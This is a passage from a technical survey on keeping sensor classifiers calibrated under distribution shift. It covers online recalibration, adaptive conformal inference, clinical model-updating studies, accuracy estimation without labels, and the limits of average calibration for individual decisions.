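Kuleshov and Ermon (2017), in *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary*, combined the guarantee with a classifier's predictions. They sort the classifier's probabilities into groups and run a separate randomised procedure within each group. The result is calibrated in the long run and almost as accurate as the original, provided accuracy is measured with a proper loss, which rewards stating the true probability. Under absolute error, which is not a proper loss, calibration can reduce accuracy. If an event happens every third time, always forecasting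 1/3 is calibrated but has an average error of 0.44, while always forecasting 0 has an average error of 0.33.

Foster and Hart (2023), in *"Calibeating"*, developed a related method with a stronger target: it aims to remove the calibration part of the Brier score without increasing the refinement part. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) gives the formal condition that the new forecasts' long-run Brier score must be no higher than the old forecasts' refinement score, apart from a small tolerance. For the pump classifier in the first section, this would mean reducing the Brier score from 0.164 to about 0.159.

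The simplest form of calibeating needs no randomness. If the forecast is between 0.7 and 0.8, the method replaces it with the share of earlier forecasts in that range that came true, perhaps 0.85. Gupta and Ramdas applied this to the output of online Platt scaling, and the combination had the lowest calibration error in their main experiments. But it isn't guaranteed to be calibrated on every sequence, and it can be slow to react. If 850 of the first 1,000 events in a range happened, but only 50 of the next 100 did, the method outputs 0.82 when the current frequency is 0.50. Online Platt scaling helps with this by moving new cases into other ranges.

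To get a guarantee for any sequence, Gupta and Ramdas use a randomised procedure in each group. With groups of width ε, the expected calibration error after T steps is at most

ε/2 + 2/(ε√T)

For ε = 0.1, this is 0.25 after 10,000 steps and 0.07 after a million, and few machines will produce a million labels. Random forecasts also cause problems for a gate, because two identical readings could receive probabilities on opposite sides of the threshold. Real sensor readings are not adversarial, so the version without randomness seems better for most devices.

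### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use feedback to adjust the size of prediction sets. (This is the adaptive method that came close to its targets on the search-and-rescue robot.) Let α be the share of sets that may miss the true class, such as 0.1. The method replaces α with a working value α_t when it computes each set. After each outcome, it updates this value:

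α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the true class and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working value by 0.009, which makes the next set larger or leaves it the same. Each success raises the value by 0.001, so nine successes cancel one miss.

The working value cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Once it is negative, the set includes every class and cannot miss, so the value rises again. Adding up all the updates then gives a bound on the average:

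|share of misses after T steps − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

For a starting value α₁ of 0.1, the bound is about 0.09 after 1,000 steps and 0.009 after 10,000. It requires no assumption about the data, but in both cases it allows 91 misses more than the target, and these can all occur in a row. If the live readings are so easy to classify that 900 sets in a row contain the true class, even as the sets shrink, the working value rises from 0.1 to 1. If the sensor then fails, the method can miss 112 times in a row before the set includes every class. The overall share of misses is then 11%, close to the target of 10%, even though the device has been wrong throughout the failure.

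*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than that of ordinary conformal prediction, because it covers only the average over the stream. A larger step size shortens the longest run of misses but makes the sets fluctuate between too large and too small. A follow-up method, in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adapts to changes in the size of the shift and provides bounds for shorter periods. Translating these bounds into a statement about the share of misses requires a smoothness assumption, which a sudden sensor failure might violate.

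Gibbs and Candès tested the original method on stock prices, using intervals meant to contain the next day's volatility 90% of the time. During the 2008 financial crisis, a version with fixed α failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive version's coverage stayed near 90%. The adaptive version performed well on all twelve stocks they examined.

Correct coverage does not guarantee that a classifier's confidence is correct. Suppose half the prediction sets contain every class and the other half contain one class each. If the single-class sets are right 80% of the time, overall coverage is 90%. A gate that acted only on single-class sets would be wrong in one in five of the cases it acted on.

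### Evidence from patient records

Hospitals have tested updating for longer than most other users of prediction models. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022), Levy, Coppa and colleagues used records of 34,912 COVID-19 patients in and around New York City. They developed a model on patients from March and April 2020 and applied it to 25,677 later patients, up to April 2022. The 28-day survival rate rose from 77% among the early patients to 89% among the later ones.

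Their system examined a window of 2,000 patients, moved it forward by 500 at a time, and updated the model when the integrated calibration index exceeded 0.03. This index is the average gap between predicted and observed risk, measured along a smooth curve. The observed death rate in a window of this size has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so chance alone should rarely trigger an update.

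Without updating, the index for the later patients was 0.119. Correcting only the offset reduced it to 0.021, and correcting both the slope and the offset reduced it to 0.016. Refitting the whole model was hardly better, at 0.014. The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.76 in every case. Over a wide range of thresholds, decisions based on the original model would have been worse than the best policy of treating all patients alike, while the updated versions were generally useful. Levy and colleagues chose the window length and the limit by comparing alternatives, which may make the results look slightly better than a hospital could have achieved at the time.

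Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, compared simple corrections with refitting when data are scarce. Their model predicted death within a year of a lung transplant. They updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015, with about 456 patients and 60 deaths per quarter. The table gives the Brier score and the calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope near 0 means that actual risk barely varies with predicted risk.

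| Strategy | Numbers to estimate | Brier score, 1-quarter window | Slope, 1-quarter window | Brier score, 8-quarter window | Slope, 8-quarter window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Correct offset | 1 | 0.113 | 0.76 | 0.113 | 0.80 |
| Correct offset and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.77 | 0.113 | 0.92 |
| Refit model | 15 | 0.118 | 0.02 | 0.113 | 0.76 |

Refitting on one quarter of data, with only about four deaths per estimated parameter, removed most of the model's value. Refitting on two years of data only matched the simple corrections on the Brier score. This supports the claim that recalibration needs fewer labels than retraining, at least when the main change is in the overall death rate, which here fell from 17.8% to 13.2%.

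Updating can also make calibration worse. Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, simulated a stable population with an event rate of 5% per year. Every updating method they tried left the model less well calibrated than not updating it. There was no real error to correct, so the updates only added noise. A trigger such as the one Levy and colleagues used would prevent many of these unnecessary updates.

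A more serious failure occurred in real data. Tanner and colleagues updated a model of the risk of catching and dying from COVID-19, using records of a million people in the UK. Converted from their logarithmic scale, the results show how many deaths occurred for each death the model predicted:

| Data for update | Test period | No update | Recalibrated | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2020 | August to October 2020 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
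| August to October 2020 | November 2020 to January 2021 | 1.8 | 24 | 0.96 |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | February to April 2021 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The autumn 2020 update recalibrated the model on a period with few deaths, just before the winter wave. The recalibrated model then predicted about one death for every 24 that occurred, while the original model was off by a factor of less than two. Refitting avoided this error, probably because the refitted model also used current local case numbers. The same error could occur with an outdoor sensor if the operator recalibrated it on summer data just before winter. If conditions alternate, adding an input that identifies the current conditions may help more than new labels.

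### Weather and fusion sensors

In *Parity Calibration*, Chung, Rumack and Gupta (2023) ran a similar test on sensor streams, predicting whether each measurement would be lower than the one before. One stream came from a weather station in Jena, Germany, and was recorded every ten minutes. Another measured reaction efficiency in an experimental fusion device in San Diego. The researchers compared Platt scaling fitted on a moving window, Platt scaling fitted on all past data, and online Platt scaling. For air pressure, they started from either a model that forecasts the value or a classifier trained directly on rises and falls. The table gives the ECE for the probability of a decrease.

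| Stream | Original | Moving window | All past data | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pressure, value forecast | 0.349 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| Air pressure, classifier | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Fusion signal | 0.257 | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.026 |

All three methods reduced the error on both streams. Online Platt scaling also raised the accuracy of the air-pressure classifier from 61% to 67%, probably because its continually updated offset captured whether the pressure had recently been rising or falling. A fixed Platt scaling with a positive slope cannot improve the ranking of predictions. Accuracy fell from 77% to 76% on the fusion signal, which fluctuates almost like random noise.

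Recalibration improved the original classifier's calibration only slightly, and that result is the most relevant to deployed systems. The larger gains came from correcting probabilities derived from a model built for a different purpose. The labels were also unusually easy to obtain because the next reading revealed the answer, whereas a pump's reading ten minutes later does not reveal whether the pump was faulty.

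### Late and selective labels

When labels arrive late, even a perfect fit is based on outdated data. In the drift example above, a delay of 1,000 labels would add 10 percentage points of error, whatever the length of the window. The lung-transplant comparison avoided this problem artificially, because each quarterly update used outcomes that a hospital would not have known until a year after the transplants. Levy and colleagues waited the full 28 days before using an outcome and found that ignoring such a delay made updating look better than it was.

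Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, explain that coherent forecasters always expect to be calibrated if they learn the outcome of every earlier event before making the next forecast. Without this feedback, they may not expect to be calibrated. Recalibration after deployment therefore suits data that drift slowly and labels that arrive quickly. For a sudden failure, the operator needs another safeguard or a correction that works without labels.

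Operators may also receive labels only for the cases they act on. Suppose a gate acts only when its confidence is at least 0.8. After a few unlucky errors, recalibration might lower every confidence below 0.8. The gate would then stop acting, and without new labels the operators would never discover that the correction was wrong.

The usual remedy is to inspect a random sample of the readings that raised no alarm and give them more weight. If engineers inspect every alarm and 2% of the remaining readings, each sampled reading counts 50 times. This removes the bias from inspecting only alarms but leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 9,800 readings raised no alarm, the engineers would inspect 196 of them. If they found two faults, the estimate would be 100 missed faults, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 360.

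Random checks do not help when acting on an alarm changes the outcome. If engineers repair a pump after an alarm and it then runs without trouble, the alarm may look false in the records. Recalibrating on such records would lower the predicted probability of the faults that repairs prevent. Jenkins and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring partly because models can change the data people later use to judge them. Engineers could avoid the problem with the pump by recording what they found when they opened it, instead of whether it later broke down.

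### Errors that recalibration leaves in place

Recalibration with a fixed increasing function cannot improve the ranking of cases. In one simulation by Tanner and colleagues, doctors gradually introduced a new treatment that the original model did not take into account. By the last quarter, the refitted model ranked a random pair of patients correctly about 76% of the time, compared with 72% for the recalibrated and original models. In a version with less data, 68% to 95% of the simulated datasets at each update had too few suitable cases to refit the model.

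Recalibrating a sensor classifier can still limit the damage while developers collect enough labels to retrain it, because a gate that acts only when the classifier's probability reaches a threshold then acts less often, as in the two-state example. The operator should monitor both the classifier's calibration error and how often the gate acts. If the classifier stays well calibrated but almost never reaches the threshold, either it needs retraining or the sensor needs replacing.

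## Can calibration be checked and restored without labels?

Recalibrating a deployed classifier, or checking that its calibration error is still below a limit, requires labels from the live stream. Sensor streams seldom provide them. Nobody can quickly confirm whether a faint radar echo was a ship, and few people write down every activity their watch tries to recognise. If operators could measure calibration from unlabelled readings, they could correct it as often as they liked and would have much less reason to prepare for shift in advance. Otherwise, they must rely on that preparation or collect labels.

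### Identical readings with different labels

Suppose the readings of the two-state sensor spread out until their distribution is exactly what doubled noise would produce. The noise may have doubled, in which case the unchanged classifier is right 69% of the time. Or extreme readings may have become more common while the probability of each state given a reading has stayed the same. That would be a covariate shift, so the classifier would still be calibrated and its accuracy would equal its mean confidence of 88%. The readings and the classifier's outputs are the same in both cases, so the operator can't use them, however many there are, to determine whether the classifier is overconfident by 19 percentage points or not at all.

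*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method of estimating live accuracy without live labels works for every kind of shift. Even someone who knew the full distribution of the old readings with their labels and the full distribution of the live readings could work out an arbitrary classifier's live accuracy only if their assumptions about the shift left a single possible value for the probability of each label given each reading.

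An operator can check and restore calibration without labels by assuming either a covariate shift or a label shift, as long as the old data contain every kind of live input or class. But the two assumptions can give different answers for the same readings. Suppose a reading of 0 originally had a 50% chance of being state A. If a label shift raises state A's share of cases to 80%, that chance rises to 80%, but if a covariate shift produced exactly the same live readings, it would still be 50%. The operator has to know from some other source which shift took place.

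### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Two popular methods estimate live accuracy from confidence. The difference of confidences (DoC) takes the accuracy on held-out data and adds the change in mean confidence:

estimated accuracy = old accuracy + (live mean confidence − old mean confidence)

This assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy stays the same, which is what the operator wants to find out.

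Garg and colleagues' average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates live accuracy using only the order of the confidence values. The developers measure accuracy on held-out data, say 84%, and find the confidence threshold that 84% of the held-out predictions exceed. The estimated live accuracy is the share of live predictions above that threshold.

For the two-state sensor, ATC's threshold is a confidence of 0.66, and the 16% of readings with lower confidence are those within 0.33 of zero. Doubling the noise spreads the readings out, so only 12% are that close to zero and ATC estimates an accuracy of 88%. Mean confidence rises from 84% to 88%, so DoC also gives 88%. Both estimates are four points above the original accuracy, but the true accuracy fell by fifteen points. The estimates would have been right if the covariate shift had spread the readings out instead.

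ATC often estimates accuracy well on images. The table gives the average error of these estimates in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the old data. The version shown measures confidence by the entropy of all the class probabilities.

| Test data | Mean confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
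| 17 classes of living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| The same 17 classes, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

Every method did much worse when the classes contained kinds of animal that the network had never seen. Garg and colleagues also analyse a simple model with one informative feature and one that only happens to correlate with the label, like the baseline of the drifting gas sensors. In this model, ATC estimates accuracy exactly if the shift changes only the strength of that correlation. It overestimates accuracy if the live values of the informative feature cover a narrower range than before.

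### Changed inputs and harmful changes

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) separates three tasks under label shift: detecting the shift, estimating its size, and correcting the predictions. The distinction also matters for other kinds of shift. Many monitoring systems only detect shifts, by comparing live inputs with training inputs and raising an alarm when they differ.

Such an alarm says little about harm. If the two-state sensor's noise is halved, the variance of its readings falls from 2 to 1.25, and the classifier's accuracy rises to 98%. If the signal is halved and the noise stays the same, the variance also falls to 1.25, but accuracy drops to 69%. A monitor that tracked the mean and variance would respond identically to both. (A histogram would tell them apart, because only the less noisy sensor produces two clear peaks.)

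A monitor can also miss a harmful change. If a regulator lowers the legal limit for nitrogen dioxide, the air and the sensors stay the same, but a classifier trained on the old limit will wrongly label some air acceptable.

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) also argue, in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, that measures of input change do not use the units of accuracy or any other performance metric. An operator therefore cannot tell from them whether the classifier has become worse, or by how much.

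### When only the class proportions change

If the operator knows that the shift is a label shift, unlabelled outputs are enough. Take a fault detector that flags 80% of faulty windows and 5% of healthy ones. Its developers calibrated it on data in which 10% of the windows were faulty, so it flagged 12.5% of them. In live use it flags 35%. If π is the new share of faulty windows, then

0.35 = 0.80π + 0.05(1 − π)

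and π is 0.40. With 1,000 independent windows, this estimate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

The next step is to rescale the probabilities. Let pₖ be the old probability of class k, and wₖ the live share of that class divided by its old share. By Bayes' rule,

new probability of class k = wₖpₖ / Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ

The overall odds of a fault have risen from 1:9 to 2:3, a factor of six. A score of 0.50 means odds of 1:1, which become 6:1, so the corrected probability is 0.86.

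Expectation maximisation is another way to estimate the class proportions. It starts from the old proportions, rescales every live probability, averages the results to get new proportions, and repeats until they stop changing. It assumes that the classifier was calibrated on the old data. Sun and colleagues prove that, under label shift, no correction of the scores beats recalibrating on the old data and then adjusting for the new class proportions. In a simulation in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), one class grew from 50% to 80% of cases. Correcting with estimated proportions gave almost the same near-perfect calibration as correcting with the true ones.

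The correction does harm if the label-shift assumption is wrong. Suppose faults still make up 10% of windows, but a failing sensor has raised the share of healthy windows that get flagged from 5% to 30%. The detector would again flag 35% of windows, but only 23% of those would be faulty, compared with 91% under the label shift. Multiplying the odds by six would then inflate probabilities that were already too high. The operator can partly guard against this by checking the whole distribution of scores. A label shift changes only the proportions in which the old score distributions for faulty and healthy windows are mixed, so a distribution that no such mixture could produce rules out a pure label shift.

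*Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) uses the same reasoning to measure calibration. Suppose 4% of the old windows had a score near 0.50 and half of these were faulty. Since faults are now four times as common, faulty windows with this score should make up 4 × 2% = 8% of the live stream. If 9.3% of all live windows have this score, then 8/9.3, or 86%, of them should be faulty, so the gap between the score and the estimated fault rate is 0.36. Repeating this for every group of scores and combining the gaps gives the calibration error.

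They tested the method on product reviews and camera-trap photographs, among other data. The table compares the method's estimates with values computed from labels. The measure uses squared gaps and is multiplied by 100, so the numbers are not comparable with ECE.

| Task and network | Old data | Live data, using labels | Live data, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, BERT | 0.29 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
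| Reviews, smaller BERT | 2.37 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| Animals, ResNet-50 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| Animals, ViT-Large | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.38 |

The estimates are good enough to show that calibration got worse and roughly by how much, though they were least accurate with few examples. Popordanoska and colleagues created these shifts by resampling existing data to change the class proportions. The label-shift assumption therefore held by design, which made this an easier test than a real sensor would be.

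### When the class proportions stay the same

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite assumption, that the sea will change what echoes look like while the proportions of ships, buoys and empty water stay about the same. If a detector reports a target in 40% of locations when only 10% can contain one, at least 30% of its predictions must be wrong, however confident it is.

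Their method assigns a class to each live output so that the totals match the old class proportions. Each assignment has a mismatch score, which is 1 minus the probability the detector gave the assigned class. The method finds the assignments with the lowest total score, and the average score is the estimated error rate. A refined version instead uses the share of scores above a threshold, which the developers set on held-out data as in ATC.

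The data came from a coastal radar in Yantai, China, which recorded about a minute of echoes every hour for almost three days. Zang and colleagues trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and applied each one to the other 70 recordings. With two classes, ATC's estimates of the error rate were off by 27 percentage points on average, DoC's by 31 and mean confidence's by 32. The new method's estimates were off by 3.8 points and its refined version's by 2.2. With five classes, the refined version's estimates were off by 6.2 points. These averages give equal weight to each range of true error rates, so recordings on which a detector failed badly count for more than they would in a simple average. The confidence-based methods were least accurate when the detector was failing, which is when an operator most needs a warning.

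The result depends on the assumption that the class proportions stay fairly stable, which was probably true over three days at one site. In the two-state sensor example, an offset of 1 makes the classifier assign 74% of readings to state A, although only half belong there. The matching method estimates an accuracy of 75%, close to the true 74%, while mean confidence is 86%. When the noise doubles instead, the predictions remain evenly split between the states, so matching changes nothing and the estimate is 88% again.

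### When only the mix of inputs changes

For covariate shift, Białek and colleagues fit a recalibration on the old examples, using importance weighting, and apply it to the live scores. They use the recalibrated scores to estimate accuracy and other measures, such as the share of alarms that are correct. For measures that are simple averages over predictions, they prove that the estimate is off by at most the remaining calibration error.

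They tested it on US census data from all 50 states, training five kinds of model on 2015 data and applying them to batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. The new method's accuracy estimates were off by 0.97 standard errors on average, where one standard error is the random variation expected in a batch of that size. Ordinary importance weighting was only slightly worse at 1.04, followed by DoC at 1.13 and assuming that accuracy had not changed at 1.62.

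These were tables of a few personal characteristics. Estimating weights is much harder with thousands of sensor values per window, and the method fails if the meaning of an input changes. For the sensor with doubled noise, the method would give 88%, like the others. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this as a general limitation of the field, because most work on estimating performance without labels makes strong assumptions about the source of a change, while in practice a new population and faulty data can occur together.

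### Recalibrating with an estimated accuracy

An operator with a good estimate of accuracy could easily recalibrate by choosing the temperature that makes the mean confidence equal to that estimate. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, tried this on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as products linked by shared buyers. The method estimates accuracy with ATC and also from how often predictions agree under small random changes to the inputs, then uses the lower estimate. On artificial graphs it cut the ECE from 0.203 to 0.100. The table shows the ECE on five real graphs with noise added to their inputs.

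| Graph | No correction | Temperature from old labels | Temperature without labels | Temperature from live labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.432 | 0.024 |
| tolokers | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.168 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.128 | 0.020 |
| questions | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

The label-free correction made calibration worse on all five graphs. On amazon-ratings, it estimated accuracy at 81% when it was actually 38%, so it raised the network's confidence to more than twice its true accuracy. A single temperature could fix the calibration on every graph, but finding it required labels. The graphs are not sensor data, but ATC, one of the two accuracy estimators, also failed on the radar echoes.

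### Adapting the classifier itself

Other methods use unlabelled live data to change the classifier, usually to regain accuracy. Their effect on calibration depends on the shift. One of the simplest methods rescales the live inputs so that their mean and variance match the training data. For the two-state sensor with an offset of 1, this corrects the shift completely. With doubled noise, it reduces the mean confidence from 88% to 83%, still far above the accuracy of 69%.

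Under a label shift, the same adjustment creates a new problem. If state A rises to 80% of cases, the mean reading rises to 0.6 although the sensor has not changed. Rescaling subtracts 0.6 from every reading and makes the classifier miss many cases of A. Accuracy falls from 84% to 71%, while mean confidence stays at about 83%.

Sharma and Tapadiva saw similar harm in blood-cell classifiers, which they tested on three new image sources with six mixes of cell types each. Rescaling the features helped when the mix was balanced or nearly so, but in 6 of the 18 cases it lowered macro-F1, an accuracy score that weights all classes equally. Encouraging the classifier to predict all classes about equally often lowered the score in 10 cases. Rescaling improved it in all 18 when the statistics were first balanced across the predicted classes. Macro-F1 does not measure calibration, but a classifier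 that loses accuracy this way can easily become overconfident.

Entropy minimisation is riskier for calibration because it adjusts the classifier to make its live predictions more confident. If it could freely rescale the two-state classifier's scores, it would push every confidence towards 100%, whatever the accuracy.

### Undoing a known physical change

Engineers often know how a sensor can change, and this knowledge can supply the assumption needed to find the correct temperature without labels. If only the noise of the two-state sensor can change, the variance of the readings is 1 + σ². A live variance of 5 then means that σ² is 4, which is also the correct temperature. If instead only the amplifier gain g can change, scaling signal and noise together, the variance is 2g². A live variance of 5 then means that g is about 1.6, which is again the correct temperature.

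*REFIT*, published by Bangxun Tang in October 2026, applies this idea to motion sensors worn on the body. When people move a watch to the other wrist or put a strap sensor back the wrong way round, the classifier receives the same motion on different axes. Turning a phone 180 degrees in a pocket, for example, reverses the signs of two of its three axes. Mirroring a sensor is more complicated, because it reverses one axis of the accelerometer and the other two axes of the gyroscope.

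To recognise the change, the method considers six families: rotations, reflections, reordered channels, flipped signs, changed gains and changed offsets. It summarises each sensor's signal in 45 statistics, such as the mean acceleration (which gravity dominates) and the correlations between axes. It fits each family on half of the wearer's data and uses the other half to measure how much of the difference from the training data that family removes. It usually chooses the family that removes the most, but prefers simpler families when the results are close. If the statistics are already within the normal range, or no family explains the difference, the method leaves the readings unchanged.

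The method corrects for the change by applying the best member of the chosen family to the raw readings and updating the network's internal normalisation, without retraining any weights. It then estimates the resulting accuracy with ATC. If the estimate is too low, the device prompts the wearer to put the sensor back properly.

Tang tested the steps separately. The most realistic test of the correction used recordings of 15 people who had put on three of their nine sensors themselves, without exact instructions. For people whose data was not used to train the classifier, accuracy was 55% without correction, 83% with the best competing method and 96% with REFIT. For sensors on the opposite side of the body, REFIT raised average accuracy from 44% to 71%. The best transformation chosen with labels would have reached 75%.

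Recognition was harder, with REFIT making the right choice 75% of the time across artificial changes and unmoved sensors. Higher confidence is a poor sign that a correction is right. An alternative that picked whichever correction made the classifier most confident was right 46% of the time and altered 65% of the unmoved sensors.

Tang tested the accuracy estimate, ATC, on 2,202 real changes of sensor position. Most moved the sensor to a different part of the body, which a change of axes cannot undo. Tang counted a correction as successful if it brought accuracy within 10 points of its normal level. ATC's AUC for distinguishing repairable cases from the others was 0.69 before the correction and 0.93 after it. For sensors on the opposite side of the body, the average error of the estimated accuracy fell from 23 to 7 percentage points.

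The likely reason is that a successful correction makes the live data resemble the training data again, which restores the relation between confidence and accuracy that ATC relies on. A simple rule kept a correction if the corrected classifier's estimated accuracy was within 10 points of the accuracy on the training group. It kept 85% of the successful corrections and rejected 95% of the failures. The corrected classifiers it kept were right 83% of the time, compared with 28% for those it rejected.

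The method needs varied data. On one dataset, 256 randomly chosen windows gave 85% accuracy, but 256 consecutive windows, about 21 minutes, gave only 50% because the wearer did few different things in that time. Tang did not measure ECE after the correction, so it is unknown whether the classifier's individual probabilities recovered along with its accuracy.

### Flagging readings when the shift is unknown

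Without such knowledge, an operator can at least mark suspicious predictions. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems* (Balditsyn, Lalanda and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to do this for activity recognition with phones and watches. The first measures the error a network trained to reconstruct sensor signals makes when reproducing the new signal. The second measures how far the signal's internal representation is from the nearest cluster of training data. The third, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the classifier 100 times with random parts switched off and measures how much its predictions vary. Each method flags a prediction when its measurement exceeds a threshold that 99% of the validation data stay below.

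They left one activity (running) and one person out of the training data, and also tested on a separate dataset with different devices and sensor positions. The table shows how often the flag was right (red for a wrong prediction, green for a correct one).

| Method | New activity | New person | New dataset | Validation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 77% | 71% | 55% | 80% |
| Distance | 70% | 73% | 70% | 80% |
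| Dropout | 21% | 74% | 40% | 81% |
| All three in sequence | 79% | 71% | 80% | 79% |

A different method was best for each shift. Dropout was best for a new person but gave a green flag to 79% of the running data, all of which the classifier necessarily got wrong. Using the methods in sequence, with a red flag if any of them raised one, was best for the new activity and the new dataset and slightly worse than the best single method for the new person. Since nobody knows in advance which shift will occur, the combination seems the sensible choice.

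The figures are more useful for comparing methods than as absolute rates. Balditsyn and colleagues report that the classifier is over 95% accurate on the validation data, and only about 1% of that data should get a red flag. Each method should therefore be right at least 94% of the time there, not 80%. A gate can use a red flag only to hold back, because the flag does not supply a corrected probability. Predictions with a green flag can still be overconfident.

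## Is calibration on average enough for individual decisions?

Even if an operator has enough labels to keep a classifier well calibrated on the live stream, calibration describes averages, and each decision concerns a single reading. Some people think the average is enough. The Alignment Forum's *Calibration*, a wiki entry on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, lists good bets and good decisions among the benefits of being well calibrated. Dietterich, in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, says the first reason to want calibrated probabilities is to make rational decisions, because someone who knows the probability of each class and the loss from each mistake can choose the action with the lowest expected loss. But *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020) points out that calibration measures average performance and does not guarantee that any individual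 probability is correct.

Part of the disagreement is over what "well-calibrated" means. Dietterich defines a well-calibrated classifier as one that gives the true probability at every input, which would be enough for any decision. But a few slides later he describes a forecaster who always says 70% as perfectly calibrated, which is true only under the usual definition. *Beyond calibration* found the same confusion in several well-known works.

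### Calibration without information

In Dietterich's example, 70% of cases belong to class 1, and the forecaster predicts class 1 every time with a confidence of 0.7. This forecast is calibrated but useless, as is any constant forecast of the base rate.

Splitting the Brier score into three parts shows what is missing. If each prediction has the mean confidence of its group, then

Brier = Σₘ wₘ(confₘ − accₘ)² − Σₘ wₘ(accₘ − acc)² + acc(1 − acc)

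where wₘ is the share of predictions in group m and acc is the overall accuracy. The first term is the calibration error. The second is the resolution, which is large if the classifier's confidence separates predictions that are usually right from those that are often wrong. The third depends only on the overall accuracy. (The refinement error from the first section is the third term minus the resolution.)

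The forecaster who always says 70% has a Brier score of 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. The pump classifier from the first section has a score of 0.005 − 0.009 + 0.168 = 0.164. Giving every prediction a confidence of 78.6%, the classifier's overall accuracy, would score 0.168, so the classifier's own confidence is hardly more informative than a constant.

The Alignment Forum entry compares two people. Person A is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident, while person B is right 90% of the time and always 99% confident. A is perfectly calibrated, but B has the better Brier score (0.10 versus 0.24). B's overconfidence is also easier to fix, because anyone who knows B's record can read "99%" as "90%".

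### Calibrated on average and wrong every night

High resolution is not enough for individual decisions either, because predictions with the same confidence can differ in accuracy. For example, a hypothetical camera classifier gives many readings a confidence of 0.95, and these predictions are correct 99% of the time in daylight but 75% at night. With five daylight readings for each night reading, the average accuracy is (5 × 0.99 + 0.75) / 6 = 0.95, which matches the stated confidence.

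Suppose acting on a wrong prediction carries a loss of 9, and holding back when the prediction was right carries a loss of 1. The standard rule is then to act when the probability of being right is above 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90, so the device acts on all these readings. At night the true probability is only 0.75, so acting is the wrong choice for every night reading. A quarter of the device's actions at night are based on wrong predictions, compared with one in a hundred during the day.

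| Rule | Cost per daylight reading | Cost per night reading | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 0.09 | 2.25 | 0.45 |
| Always hold back | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Act by day, hold back at night | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

In this table, acting every time is the best policy for a device that has only the confidence score. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* proves more generally that, for yes-or-no decisions, no rule using only the score has a lower expected cost than recalibrating and then applying the threshold derived from the costs. But a device that also takes into account whether it is night can reduce the cost by more than half.

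Relying on the average does no harm if the threshold lies outside the range of the hidden probabilities. With a threshold of 0.70, acting would be right day and night. With a threshold of 0.97, the device would never act, although it should in daylight. The classifier's calibration is the same in all three cases, so whether calibration on average is enough depends on the decision.

The paper also limits the avoidable cost without identifying the groups. Let c be the average accuracy at some confidence level, t the threshold, V the variance of the true probabilities around c, and S the sum of the two costs. Then

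avoidable cost ≤ (S/2) × (√(V + (c − t)²) − |c − t|)

Here V is 0.008 and S is 10, so the limit is 0.26. The actual avoidable cost is 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25. For a given variance, the limit is highest when c equals t, so hidden differences matter most for readings where the decision is close.

Low calibration error is not necessary for good decisions either. If a classifier outputs 0.99 when the true probability is 0.95, a gate with a threshold of 0.90 still acts correctly. This may be why expected calibration error barely correlated with how much recalibration improved decisions in the paper's experiments, which applied six pretrained language models to 14 collections of possible hate speech. Isotonic regression did better than the more elaborate recalibration methods, and methods that could distinguish texts with the same score brought further gains. The experiments used texts, but the same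 mathematics applies to sensor readings.

*Beyond calibration* looked for such hidden differences in 15 image networks. It took predictions with similar confidence, used a decision tree to divide them into regions according to the network's internal representation, and compared the regions' accuracy on other images. It found little or no difference on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On paintings, toys and other unusual versions of the same objects, most networks were overconfident in some regions and underconfident in others, even after isotonic regression had corrected their calibration on average. Average calibration therefore seems least informative about individual predictions after a shift, which is when operators are most likely to rely on recalibration.

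### One reading, many classes

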